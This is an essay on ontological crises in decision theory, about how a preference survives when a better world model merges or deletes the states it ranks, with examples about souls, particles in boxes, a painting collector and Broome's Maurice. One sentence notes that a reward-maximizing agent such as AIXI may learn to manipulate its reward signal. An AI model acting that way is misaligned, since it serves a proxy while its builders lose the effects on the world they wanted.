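# What happens to a preference when a better world model erases the distinction it rests on

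## How a better world model can erase a difference someone cares about

An agent, human or artificial, faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its new model of the world doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) applied the term to artificial agents, but the problem is older and mostly a human one. People have cared about immortal souls, free choices that no earlier cause settles, and a vital force that separates living matter from dead. Many of them, or their descendants, came to accept accounts of the world that include none of these. What should then happen to the old preference is a question for decision theory, and philosophers have debated versions of it in work on personal identity and free will.

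The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gives an example in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Programmers give an AI the goal of maximizing the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that other goals in everyday terms, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to be "undefined". Only goals in purely physical terms, such as energy or entropy, are sure to stay well defined as the AI learns more, and he sees no reason to think those goals would be good for anyone.

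The goal in the soul case may still be defined. If there are no souls, the number of souls in heaven is zero whatever the AI does, so the goal has the same value in every outcome and gives the AI no reason to do one thing over another. Alternatively, if the word "soul" has no meaning in the new science, the goal's value is undefined in every outcome. The difference matters once the AI has other goals as well. When the AI adds up the values of its goals, a term that is always zero doesn't change which outcome it prefers, but an undefined term makes the whole sum undefined.

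### The basic terms

A world model, or ontology, is an agent's account of what exists and which states the world can be in. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, writes it as a pair (p, T). The agent learns about the state of the world only through noisy, incomplete observations, and p gives the probabilities that connect states with observations. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. A world model can be wrong, as when a delivery drone has a mislabeled map.

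An agent strictly prefers one state to another if it ranks the first higher, and it is indifferent if it ranks them exactly equal. Indifference differs from having no ranking. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will prefer whichever one adds a free breakfast, but someone who cannot compare the holidays may still have no preference after the breakfast is added.

A utility function assigns a number to each state, with a higher number for a state the agent strictly prefers and equal numbers for states between which it is indifferent. The function is defined only on the states of a particular world model, so an agent that replaces its model is left with a function over states it no longer believes in. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep some region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum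 model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not be mentioned at all, so the agent cannot tell from the new model how good a given state is. De Blanc proposes translating the old function to the new states by a fixed procedure.

The standard human example is a believer losing faith in God. LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the discussion of these crises, describes motivations that suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, after which the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view.

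### Parts, mergers and absences

Temperature and God are rather different cases, though they are easy to confuse. At least three kinds of discovery can disrupt a preference.

A better world model may show that the valued thing consists of parts. Heat is the motion of molecules, but it still exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, discusses similar cases in *Mixed Reference* (2012). A computer model of the airflow around a Boeing 747 may not represent quarks, but the airplane is still made of them, and the sentence "this 747 has wings" is still true. Likewise, "there are apples on the table" can be true even if fundamental physics does not include apples, as long as some rule sorts the low-level states of the universe into those that count as apples on the table and those that do not. A preference for apples can then continue unchanged, provided someone can supply the rule.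 A rough rule is enough for apples because it matters little whether a wax one counts, but borderline cases of pain matter a great deal.

Two states that were separate in the old model may also turn out to be the same state (merged states). Or the thing someone values may not exist, like the souls in Tegmark's story, so the states containing it never occur (an absent entity).

One way to tell a merger from an absence is to ask which of the two old states the world was in all along. A vitalist distinguishes a living body with a vital force from one with exactly the same chemistry and no such force. Someone who gives up vitalism can answer that every living body was the second kind. After a merger, the question has no answer, because there was never a fact about which of the two states the world was in.

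A discovery can explain what a thing is or show that it does not exist, and the same thinker can make both kinds about related things. Bishop Berkeley, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes him, held that tables and chairs reduce to collections of ideas, and he denied that matter exists. A follower who valued his furniture lost nothing, but one who valued matter now valued something he believed did not exist. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction. Clearing a haunted mine of gnomes means concluding that there are none, while explaining a rainbow leaves it in the sky. He thinks that people who first hear a physical account of choice often confuse the two, deleting choices from their old picture and imagining that what remains is slavery to physics. Others would answer that choice in the libertarian sense, free of prior causes, does not exist, just as the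 gnomes do not. So the classification is often disputed, and two people who agree on all the physics may disagree about which kind of discovery they have made.

Is it worse to find that a thing one values is unreal, or only that it is not fundamental? There is a good argument for the first answer. Yudkowsky's "Great Reductionist Thesis" holds that anything meaningful can eventually find expression in terms of physical facts and logic. If that is right, then whatever real thing a person values has some description in the new model, and the value can go where the description points. An unreal thing comes with no such guarantee. (The thesis is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky stresses how much work each single reduction takes.)

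However, if a world model contains gods, people and matter, setting the number of gods to zero leaves everything else in place, and most of the person's other preferences still make sense. Rewriting "self" or "pain" in terms of particles disturbs nearly every value at once, and nobody has managed it. The disagreement seems to be about two kinds of difficulty, describing the world and deciding what to want. A world without gods is easy to describe, but it is hard to say what a devout person should now want. The description is the hard part with pain, and if someone ever completes it, there may be little left to decide.

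### Two particles in two boxes

The clearest example of a merger comes from physics. In a simple case, two particles can each be in the left or right box, and nothing else about them can vary. If the particles carry labels, A and B, there are four arrangements: both left, both right, A left with B right, and B left with A right.

In quantum mechanics, particles of the same kind have no such labels. Swapping two bosons, such as photons, leaves their quantum state unchanged, so three arrangements remain: both left, both right, and one in each box. Swapping two fermions, such as electrons, reverses the sign of the state. If both were in the same box, the swap would also change nothing, so the state would have to equal its own negative. Only zero does, and zero is not a possible state, so the only remaining arrangement is one in each box.

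| Particles | Possible arrangements | Number | Chance of one in each box, if all arrangements are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | both left; both right; A left, B right; B left, A right | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | both left; both right; one in each | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | one in each | 1 | 1 |

The chances in the last column differ, so the merger changes what the model predicts. For instance, the counting rule for bosons gives the correct spectrum for the light from a hot body.

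Suppose someone wants particle A on the left. In the old model, she gives utility 1 to "both left" and to "A left, B right", and 0 to the other two arrangements. If the particles are fermions, there is only one state, so she has nothing left to rank. If they are bosons, she can still rank "both left" above "both right", because if "A" still referred to anything, A would be on the left in the first and on the right in the second. But the state with one particle in each box replaces two old arrangements, one with utility 1 and one with utility 0, and she cannot find out which one she has by looking more closely.

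Someone who wants to keep the labels can assign a probability of 1/6 to each of the two mixed arrangements and 1/3 to each of the other two. The predictions then match those for bosons in every respect. The labels remain in the model, but they make no difference to anything that person will ever observe.

### Why a predictive model drops such differences

A model judged only by its predictions may lose labels of that kind. If two hidden states, s and s′, give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does, then replacing both with a single state changes no predictions, so keeping them apart doesn't improve the model's score. The model doesn't have to merge them, but most methods of choosing between models also favor the smaller of two that predict equally well, and these methods would select the model that merges s and s′.

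The condition is stricter than it may look because it covers the whole future. De Blanc describes an agent that moves along a corridor of four squares and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The two middle squares look the same, but a step to the right reaches the end from only one of them, so a good predictive model distinguishes them. A better model may erase a difference only if no series of actions, however long, would ever reveal it. Many conceptions of the soul make its presence undetectable in this way. The difference between a person and a perfect duplicate who has taken that person's place is also undetectable.

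An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its own observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way by trying to maximize the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Most people also care about more than their own observations. A parent, for example, wants their child to be safe, and convincing reports of the child's safety would not be enough.

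Prediction is not the only possible test. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, researchers often want to shrink a large set of states to a manageable one, a step they call state abstraction. Methods for doing so differ mainly in what they preserve, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) observes, and one of the strictest is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar, in the definition that *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives, when every action yields the same immediate reward in both and also the same probabilities for what comes next, ignoring differences between states that are themselves bisimilar. In symbols, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states:

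r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The first condition, on rewards, depends on what the agent is after, while the second concerns dynamics. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that has to wash the dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper changes neither its rewards nor the movements of the dishes, so two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper can count as one state, even though the robot can see the wallpaper. Bisimulation can therefore drop a difference that a model of everything the robot sees would have to keep. It can also keep a difference that a purely predictive model would drop, if the two states differ only in reward.

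Some abstractions that take account of reward preserve less. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize five types from their 2006 unified treatment of the subject. The strictest preserves the one-step model, including rewards, and amounts to bisimulation. A looser type groups states in which each action has the same value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The loosest groups states that need only share an optimal action. Suppose a traveler's best move is to walk north from both a warm inn and a frozen field. The loosest type may merge the two, although the traveler would much rather be at the inn. The merged model still gives the right move but can no longer represent that preference.

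A believer in souls could protect the difference by insisting on a model that respects reward, but only up to a point. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a number that the agent receives, so a difference in reward is already a difference in what reaches the agent. A soul sends no such signal. The believer could consistently add the utility difference by hand and keep two states in the model for its sake. But since both states make every observation equally likely, no evidence could ever shift the odds between them. Caring about the difference is a reason to keep it in the model, but it isn't evidence that the difference exists.

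### Four responses

Someone in this position can respond in four main ways. Forced indifference is the view that an agent must rank equally any things its new world model does not distinguish. Elimination removes the concern, so the person would no longer care about souls even if they existed. Retention keeps the concern unchanged and adds the judgment, perhaps a sad one, that the world does not satisfy it. Reinterpretation attaches the old concern to something in the new world model, such as the continuity of a person's memories and character.

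## When the old ranking must be lost and when it can be kept

A person can keep an old preference in its original form only if some ranking of the new states can express it. Whether such a ranking exists depends on which states have merged and how the person used to rank them. The derivations and numbers below are worked examples, not published results, though mathematicians who study ordered sets have proved general versions of several of them.

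### Preferences between merged states

If someone strictly prefers state a to state b, and her new world model replaces both with a single state, n, then no ranking of the new states can reproduce her preference. The ranking would have to put n above itself, but strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats this as part of what the concept means. By asymmetry, if n were better than itself, it would also not be better than itself, which is a contradiction. A utility function can't reproduce the preference either, because it assigns n one number, and no number is greater than itself.

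This proof holds however strong the old preference was and whatever the reasons for it. But it covers only rankings of the new states, so the same person may still think that a would have been better if a and b had really been different.

Some mergers preserve the old ranking. Bakkelund (2020), in *Order preserving hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, identifies which ones, starting from a practical problem. Engineers had copied machine designs in an industrial database and given the copies new identifiers, and the owners later wanted to find the equivalent parts. Records for a part often resemble those for its own sub-parts, so ordinary clustering methods tend to group them together, even though a valve can't replace the engine it belongs to. Bakkelund proves that merging a set of items, and leaving everything else alone, preserves every strict ranking if and only if no item in the set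 ranked above another. For a person who can compare all states, the only mergers that meet this condition are between states she already ranked equally.

In the database, the ordering is a fact about the machines, so it can rule out a merger. The old preference of an agent in an ontological crisis can't do this, because it isn't evidence that the two states differ. If the merger and the ranking conflict, the agent has to give up the ranking.

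If someone cannot compare every pair of states, two mergers that are safe separately can be inconsistent together. Suppose she prefers b to a and d to c, and can make no other comparisons. She can safely merge a with d, which puts the merged state below b and above c. She can also safely merge b with c. But if she does both, bc is better than ad because b was better than a, and ad is better than bc because d was better than c. Bakkelund's general condition is that the old rankings, once carried over to the merged states, must not form a loop.

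### Never reversing an old preference

Since some strict preferences must be lost, a weaker requirement is that the new ranking may turn an old preference into a tie but may never reverse it. The drawback of this "no-reversal rule" is that it also creates ties involving states that have not merged with anything.

Suppose a collector prefers a master's original painting (a) to an original by his pupil (b), and prefers the pupil's original to a perfect duplicate of the master's painting (c). She then adopts a world model that doesn't distinguish originals from perfect duplicates, so a and c become one state, n. She may not rank b above n, because she preferred a to b, and she may not rank n above b, because she preferred b to c. If she can still compare the two, she must regard the pupil's painting as exactly as good as the master's, even though nothing about the pupil's painting has changed.

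Williams (2023), in *A survey of congruences and quotients of partially ordered sets*, uses the same three-item pattern to show why merging parts of an ordering doesn't always produce an ordering. When the top and bottom items merge, the middle item ranks both above and below the merged item. The standard repair treats any two items that each rank above the other as equal, which here leaves only one item.

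For a strict ranking of any finite number of states, Jenča and Sarkoci (2011), in *Linear extensions and order-preserving poset partitions*, give a simple test of whether a set of mergers preserves the order. It does exactly when no group has a gap, meaning that any state ranked between two members of a group also belongs to it. With n states, 2ⁿ⁻¹ groupings pass this test. For three states, that is four of the five possible groupings, and the collector's is the one that fails. For ten states, it is 512 out of 115,975. Real mergers are not random, but physicists don't choose them to suit anyone's preferences, so there is no general reason to expect a grouping without gaps.

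The collector can escape the tie by declining to compare n with b. She then reverses no preference, since she ranks neither above the other. Her position differs from indifference because, as with the two holidays, a small improvement to one option might not make her prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that more knowledge or reflection would fill in a single way, those that the person could fill in several ways, and those that cannot be filled. More knowledge would probably not fill the collector's gap, because she already knows everything her new model contains about the two paintings. But leaving them unranked gives her no guidance if she can save only one from a fire.

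### Happiness with a bonus for souls

A numerical example shows how far the ties can spread. Suppose a person's utility for a life depends on its happiness, h, which is a whole number from 0 to 10, and on whether it has a soul, which adds a fixed bonus. The old model has 22 states. In the new model, equally happy lives with and without a soul are the same state, so 11 states remain, one for each level of happiness.

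If the bonus is 100, the new state with h = 3 replaces two old states with utilities 3 and 103, and the new state with h = 7 replaces two with utilities 7 and 107. Since 103 is greater than 7, the no-reversal rule forbids ranking h = 7 above h = 3. Since 107 is greater than 3, it also forbids ranking h = 3 above h = 7. The two new states must therefore tie, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair. Someone who always preferred happier lives, other things being equal, must now be indifferent between the happiest life and the least happy one.

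If the bonus is 0.5, the state with h = 3 replaces two old states with utilities 3 and 3.5, and the state with h = 4 replaces two with utilities 4 and 4.5. Every old version of the happier life was better than every old version of the less happy one, so the person can rank all 11 states by happiness. She loses only the preference for souls, which she had to lose anyway.

In general, the old states behind a new state n span a range of utilities, from a lowest value L(n) to a highest value H(n). Two new states m and n must tie if

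L(m) ≤ H(n) and L(n) ≤ H(m),

which means that their ranges overlap or at least touch. The proof is short. By the first inequality, the best old version of n was at least as good as the worst old version of m, so n must rank at least as high as m. By the second, m must rank at least as high as n.

Ties are also transitive, so if m ties with n, and n ties with a third state, then m ties with the third state too, even if the ranges of those two are far apart. With a bonus of 1.5, for example, the ranges for h = 0 and h = 1 overlap, and so do those for each later pair of neighbors. So h = 0 ties with h = 10, even though in the old model the happiest life without a soul had utility 10 and the least happy life with one had only 1.5.

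| Bonus for a soul | Utilities behind h = 0 | Utilities behind h = 1 | Utilities behind h = 2 | Happiness ranking under the no-reversal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 2 and 2.5 | Kept |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | Lost, if old ties must also stay ties |
| 1.5 | 0 and 1.5 | 1 and 2.5 | 2 and 3.5 | Lost |
| 100 | 0 and 100 | 1 and 101 | 2 and 102 | Lost |

These are the only ties the rule forces. Williams describes a general procedure that carries every old ranking over to the new states, adds whatever follows by transitivity, and ties any states that end up ranked both ways. No order-preserving ranking can have fewer ties. In the example, states can therefore keep their old order if their ranges neither meet nor are connected by a chain.

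Whether states whose ranges touch at only one point must tie depends on how one reads the rule. Williams defines an order-preserving map as one that preserves every relation of the form "p is at most q". Such a map also preserves ties, because two tied states are each at most as good as the other. A more lenient reading protects only strict preferences, so states whose ranges touch at one point need not tie.

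The example of particles in boxes gives a reason to prefer the lenient reading. The person who wants particle A on the left gave utility 1 to "both left" and 0 to "both right". For bosons, a single state with one particle in each box replaces two arrangements, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If old ties must be kept, this mixed state ties with "both left" and also with "both right", so all three tie. If only strict preferences must be kept, she can rank "both left" first, the mixed state second and "both right" last, which seems clearly better.

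The lenient reading doesn't help when ranges really overlap, and there the no-reversal rule has a worse problem. The threshold for losing the happiness ranking is a bonus of about 1 because happiness comes in steps of 1. If it came in tenths, a bonus of 0.5 would be more than enough. If happiness were continuous, any positive bonus would be enough, because even a bonus of 0.01 would create a chain of slightly overlapping ranges from the least happy life to the happiest. So a person who cared enormously about happiness and very slightly about souls would lose her entire ranking of happiness. It is hard to believe that rationality requires this, which counts heavily against the rule.

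One might try to save the rule by stopping the chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes representing preferences by assigning each option an interval instead of a single number. One option is better than another only if its whole interval lies higher. With a bonus of 1.5, the person would then be indifferent between lives one level apart, but would prefer a life at h = 2 to one at h = 0. Indifference is no longer transitive, which seems reasonable in a well-known example from the encyclopedia. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbors, but anyone can tell the first cup from the last.

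This preserves part of the happiness ranking, but not when the bonus is 100, because every interval then overlaps every other. It also changes what indifference means. If someone improves one of two overlapping lives by 0.1, the intervals will usually still overlap, and the person will still prefer neither. A person with no ranking behaves the same way, so the proposal looks more like the collector's refusal to compare than a theory of ties.

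Even where the happiness ranking survives the merger, it may not settle choices under risk. Suppose the bonus is again 0.5, and the person gives each new state a utility between those of the old states it replaces. She could choose 0, 1.5 and 2 for the first three levels of happiness, and then prefer a certain life at h = 1 to an even chance of h = 0 or h = 2. But she could equally choose 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and prefer the gamble. Both choices respect the order of the states, and the no-reversal rule doesn't favor either.

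### Comparing like with like

The person with the bonus of 100 preferred happier lives, both among lives with souls and among lives without them, but under the no-reversal rule her opinions about souls override this preference. A different rule ranks new state x above new state y if x was better than y both with souls and without them. It can be called the same-status rule, because it compares only lives with the same soul status. Under this rule h = 7 ranks above h = 3, because 107 is greater than 103 and 7 is greater than 3. The size of the bonus and the number of happiness levels no longer matter.

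The rule reverses some old preferences. The person used to prefer a life at h = 3 with a soul (utility 103) to a life at h = 7 without one (utility 7), and she now ranks h = 7 higher. Her old preference rested entirely on the soul, which she now thinks makes no difference. On happiness alone, she always preferred the life at h = 7. It seems reasonable to keep her preferences about happiness and give up comparisons that depended on the erased difference.

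People often mean their preferences in this limited way. Craig Boutilier and his coauthors quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He did not mean that any round table would beat any square table, only that it would beat one of similar height, wood and price. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, build a method for representing preferences from statements of this kind. Their central condition is preferential independence. In the soul example, happiness is preferentially independent of souls if, for any two levels of happiness x and x′,

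(x, soul) ≽ (x′, soul) if and only if (x, no soul) ≽ (x′, no soul),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". When the condition holds, the person has one ranking of happiness, which she can state without mentioning souls, and she can take it into a model that has none.

Independence can hold in only one direction, so that one value can survive the loss of another that could not have survived without it. In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, but prefers white wine with the fish soup and red wine with the vegetable soup. If the diner can no longer distinguish the wines, the preference for fish soup is unaffected. But if the diner can no longer distinguish the soups, there is no longer any answer to which wine is better.

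The same-status rule also helps the collector once she states one more preference. Her three states were an original of the master's painting, a duplicate of it, and an original of the pupil's. Suppose she would also prefer a duplicate of the master's painting to a duplicate of the pupil's. Then the master's painting was better whether the two were originals or duplicates, and she can rank it higher in a model that doesn't distinguish originals from duplicates. If she has no view about duplicates of the pupil's painting, she can't use the rule. It requires matching the old versions of one state with those of another, which isn't possible in every merger.

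How well the rule works depends on the form of the old utility function. If the function was h plus a bonus, the rule succeeds completely, even for choices under risk, because each extra point of happiness was worth the same with or without a soul. The bonus becomes a constant, and adding a constant to every state's utility changes no decision.

Now suppose that a life has utility h if it has a soul and zero if it doesn't. This may be closer to what many believers think, since they may doubt that happiness in a soulless being is worth anything. If there are souls, h = 7 is better than h = 3, but if there are none, the two are equally good. The rule as stated does not rank the two, because h = 7 is better in only one of the two cases.

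The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a slightly weaker version, which combines rankings when no two of them strictly rank the same pair in opposite ways. One option ranks above another if at least one of the rankings puts it higher, and otherwise they tie. Combining the rankings for ensouled and soulless lives in this way restores the happiness ranking. The result contradicts none of her strict preferences between two ensouled lives or two soulless ones, but it overrides her considered view that happiness without a soul is worthless. Someone who held that view firmly could fairly object that ranking two soulless lives as equal is also a judgment, and that the method treats it as having no opinion.

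Finally, suppose the utility is h with a soul and minus h without one. A person might have this utility if a soulless creature that seems happy struck her as a kind of fraud, and a worse one the happier it seemed. She prefers h = 7 to h = 3 when souls are present, and the reverse when they aren't. The same-status rule fails, and so does its weaker version, since the two rankings conflict. The encyclopedia lists several ways of handling conflicts, but the mechanical ones don't help here. Adding the two utilities gives zero for every level of happiness, while letting opposed preferences cancel out or taking a majority vote between the two rankings gives a tie. She could give one ranking more weight or change one of them, but either would require a new judgment about what matters, which her old preferences don't contain.

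Decision theorists have studied all three patterns. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* covers nine independence concepts, some of which allow preferences to give way to complete indifference or to reverse when other things change. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* derives three forms of utility function from assumptions of this general kind. One form is additive, like h plus a bonus. If utility has no upper or lower limit, either the additive form holds or preferences over some attribute reverse.

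Someone whose values are not additive can still keep the old ranking if the preference that reverses is for the attribute the new model leaves out. An example is the utility that counts happiness only in lives with souls, where h has no upper or lower limit and negative values represent misery. A soul then makes a happy life better and a miserable one worse, so the preference for souls reverses, but the preference for happiness never does. Since the new model leaves out souls, this reversal does not affect the ranking the person wants to keep.

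### When the entity is absent

The results so far depend on the assumption that lives with and without souls are really the same states. Most people who stop believing in souls would instead say that souls don't exist, so every life was always soulless. On that view, the 11 states with souls never occur, the 11 states without them remain, and no two states merge.

In this case the person can keep the old ranking unchanged. The comparison between h = 7 without a soul and h = 3 without a soul depends only on those two states, and both remain with their old utilities. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because no state has to rank above itself. Ties cannot spread either. Even with a bonus of 100, the person still prefers happier lives by the same amounts as before.

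What changes is which parts of the scale she can reach. With the bonus of 100, the best life used to have utility 110, and the best one available now has utility 10. If the absent entity was something bad, such as a demon that lowered utility by 100, the bottom of the scale becomes unreachable instead, and the discovery is good news. (With a bonus of 0.5 the missing states lie all through the scale, but the maximum falls only from 10.5 to 10.)

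Her behavior may still change a great deal. While she believed in souls, she would have given up all ten points of happiness for anything more than a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of having one. Now happiness decides every choice, unless she still gives souls some small probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of this kind of change. An agent who accepts a new proposition keeps the same utilities for complete possible worlds and re-evaluates everything else using the new probabilities. For example, a person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, but she still prefers healthy teeth. Learning that there are no souls fits this model well, but a merger doesn't, because it changes the set of possible worlds, which the model takes as given.

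The same contrast appears in de Blanc's method for translating utility functions, which maps each new state to old states and uses their utilities. For an absent entity, the natural map sends each remaining state to itself, and nothing is lost. After a merger, the map has to give the merged state one of the old utilities or some average of them. In de Blanc's own test case, which involves neither a merger nor an absence, an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four squares discovers that there are five. His program matches the new middle square to the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half each. Both had utility 0, so the new square also gets 0, and the right end keeps its utility of 1. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new middle square a utility of about 0.5.

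Keeping the old ranking is not always a comfort, though. The three utility functions give very different results when souls are absent:

| Old utility | If souls merge, under the same-status rule | If souls are absent |
|---|---|---|
| h, plus a bonus for a soul | Happier lives are better | Happier lives are better |
| h with a soul, zero without | No verdict; happier lives are better under the weaker version | All lives are equally good |
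| h with a soul, minus h without | No verdict | Happier lives are worse |

Someone who valued happiness only in lives with souls keeps her ranking, but every life that can occur is tied in it. If someone who saw soulless happiness as a fraud decides that souls were absent all along, then by her old values she should prefer the least happy life available. If she decides instead that there was never a difference between having a soul and lacking one, those values give her no ranking of happiness at all.

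## The case for required indifference

If two states merge in the new model, no ranking of the new states can express a preference between them. Required indifference is the stronger claim that the preference itself is irrational, even if the person finds another way to express it.

### Why a preference needs a difference

Someone who prefers x to y should be willing to give up something for x, if only a penny. It is usually easy to say what the penny buys, such as a better taste or a longer life. But if x and y do not differ in any respect, the penny buys nothing, and by her own account she ends up a penny poorer.

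If x and y do not differ, then x with a free breakfast differs from y only by the breakfast, so anyone who likes breakfast should prefer x with the breakfast. This small improvement would settle the choice, which supports indifference between x and y and not just the lack of a ranking.

The argument assumes little about rationality. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes David Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Hume adds that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it, and that even then the fault lies in the judgment. A preference between merged states always involves the false judgment that there are two states. So even on Hume's view, a former believer has a judgment to correct, and once she corrects it, her preference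 has no object.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "the model does not distinguish the two states" to "the two states do not differ". Suppose someone's great-grandmother died either peacefully or in pain, and no trace remains to show which. A purely predictive model could treat the two pasts as one state, since they lead to the same future. Her descendant may still hope that she died peacefully, and it would be strange to call this irrational, because he believes there is a fact about how she died and his model leaves it out.

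Requiring indifference to every distinction a model omits is too strong. The requirement is much more plausible for a person who believes that the distinction reflects no real difference.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993) that rationality must sometimes require indifference. He was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences. His argument begins with a man called Maurice, who must choose between holidays.

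Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes the case clearly. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle:

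home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home,

where ≻ means "is strictly better than". This violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. Yet each of his reasons makes sense.

Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome involves no cowardice, but staying at home after turning down the mountains does. With four outcomes, the cycle disappears:

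home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

The reply is reasonable, but anyone with cyclic preferences can give it. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to dislike certain pairings. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. The same method removes any cycle, so if people may split outcomes without limit, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

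Broome offers two remedies. His principle of individuation allows a person to count outcomes as different only if they are separated by a justifier, meaning a difference that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His rational requirement of indifference lets her split outcomes as finely as she likes, but she must rank two of them equally if no justifier separates them. If Herb's pairings are not justifiers, either remedy restores the cycle. He either has only one outcome called "Fiat", under the principle, or has two that he must rank equally, under the requirement, so he can't put one at the top and the other at the bottom. Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

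A moderate Humean can't accept either, in Broome's view, because both rule out particular preferences and not just inconsistent combinations. But without them, consistency doesn't constrain anyone's choices. So a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", as Mamou quotes him. An extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences.

The principle of individuation fits merged states better than the requirement of indifference does, because ranking two outcomes equally takes two outcomes, and a merger leaves one. The requirement fits someone who keeps a redundant distinction in her model, such as a person who still labels identical photons A and B. If she no longer believes the labels correspond to anything, she should value "A left, B right" and "B left, A right" equally.

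But mergers require much less than Broome's full principle. Applying that principle to Maurice means deciding whether cowardice is a good enough reason for a preference, and people can disagree about this. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would stay home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a justifier. A person who thinks the supposed difference does not exist doesn't have to make any such judgment. She only has to count one thing once, which a Humean can accept without giving anything up.

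The argument doesn't extend to entities that turn out not to exist. If souls existed, having one and lacking one could be very different conditions, and someone might have good reasons to care which she was in. Discovering that nobody has a soul doesn't make the two conditions alike, just as the dodo's extinction doesn't make a world with dodos the same as a world without them. A person who thinks souls don't exist can consistently prefer having one, even though she can never get one.

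### What the Humean replies protect

Broome's critics think he gives rationality too much authority over what people may care about. Their replies differ, but each is relevant to the former believer as well as to Maurice.

Philip Pettit (1991) argued that decision theory is incomplete. Mamou explains that, for Pettit, options motivate people only through their properties. A man may want to go to the movies but know that going will disappoint his mother, so the outing attracts him in one respect and not in another. Decision theory starts from his attitudes to whole outcomes and does not determine which outcomes are the same. Pettit would settle that question using the ordinary psychology of belief and desire, a step Mamou finds unsupported.

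If properties do drive preferences, though, Pettit's account leads to indifference without any special rule requiring it. The former believer thinks that the two supposed states share all their properties, so no property could make her prefer one to the other.

James Dreier (1996) proposed a test that depends on the person's other preferences. Maurice's revised ranking implies that he prefers staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because staying home would be cowardly whenever mountaineering was the alternative, but he can imagine the comparison. If he has the preference, his original choices were consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it but did not care about the relation between the options, those choices were irrational.

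The test seems to exclude some reasonable preferences and allow some irrational ones. Mamou describes Mauricette, who prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she would be homesick in Rome, knowing she could have stayed home. Her cycle seems as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she need not have the imagined preference that Dreier requires of Maurice. Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test, since he really does like Fiat-next-to-Renault better than Volkswagen, and so on around the cycle, yet his choices still look irrational.

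On Dreier's proposal, a person may have preferences about situations she could never choose between. This works well for entities that turn out not to exist, since someone can still imagine having a soul and prefer it. But when a better model merges two states into one, she has no distinction left to imagine. Maurice can picture staying at home with and without the option of going to the mountains, but someone who thinks there is no fact about which photon is on the left can't picture two ways for that fact to turn out.

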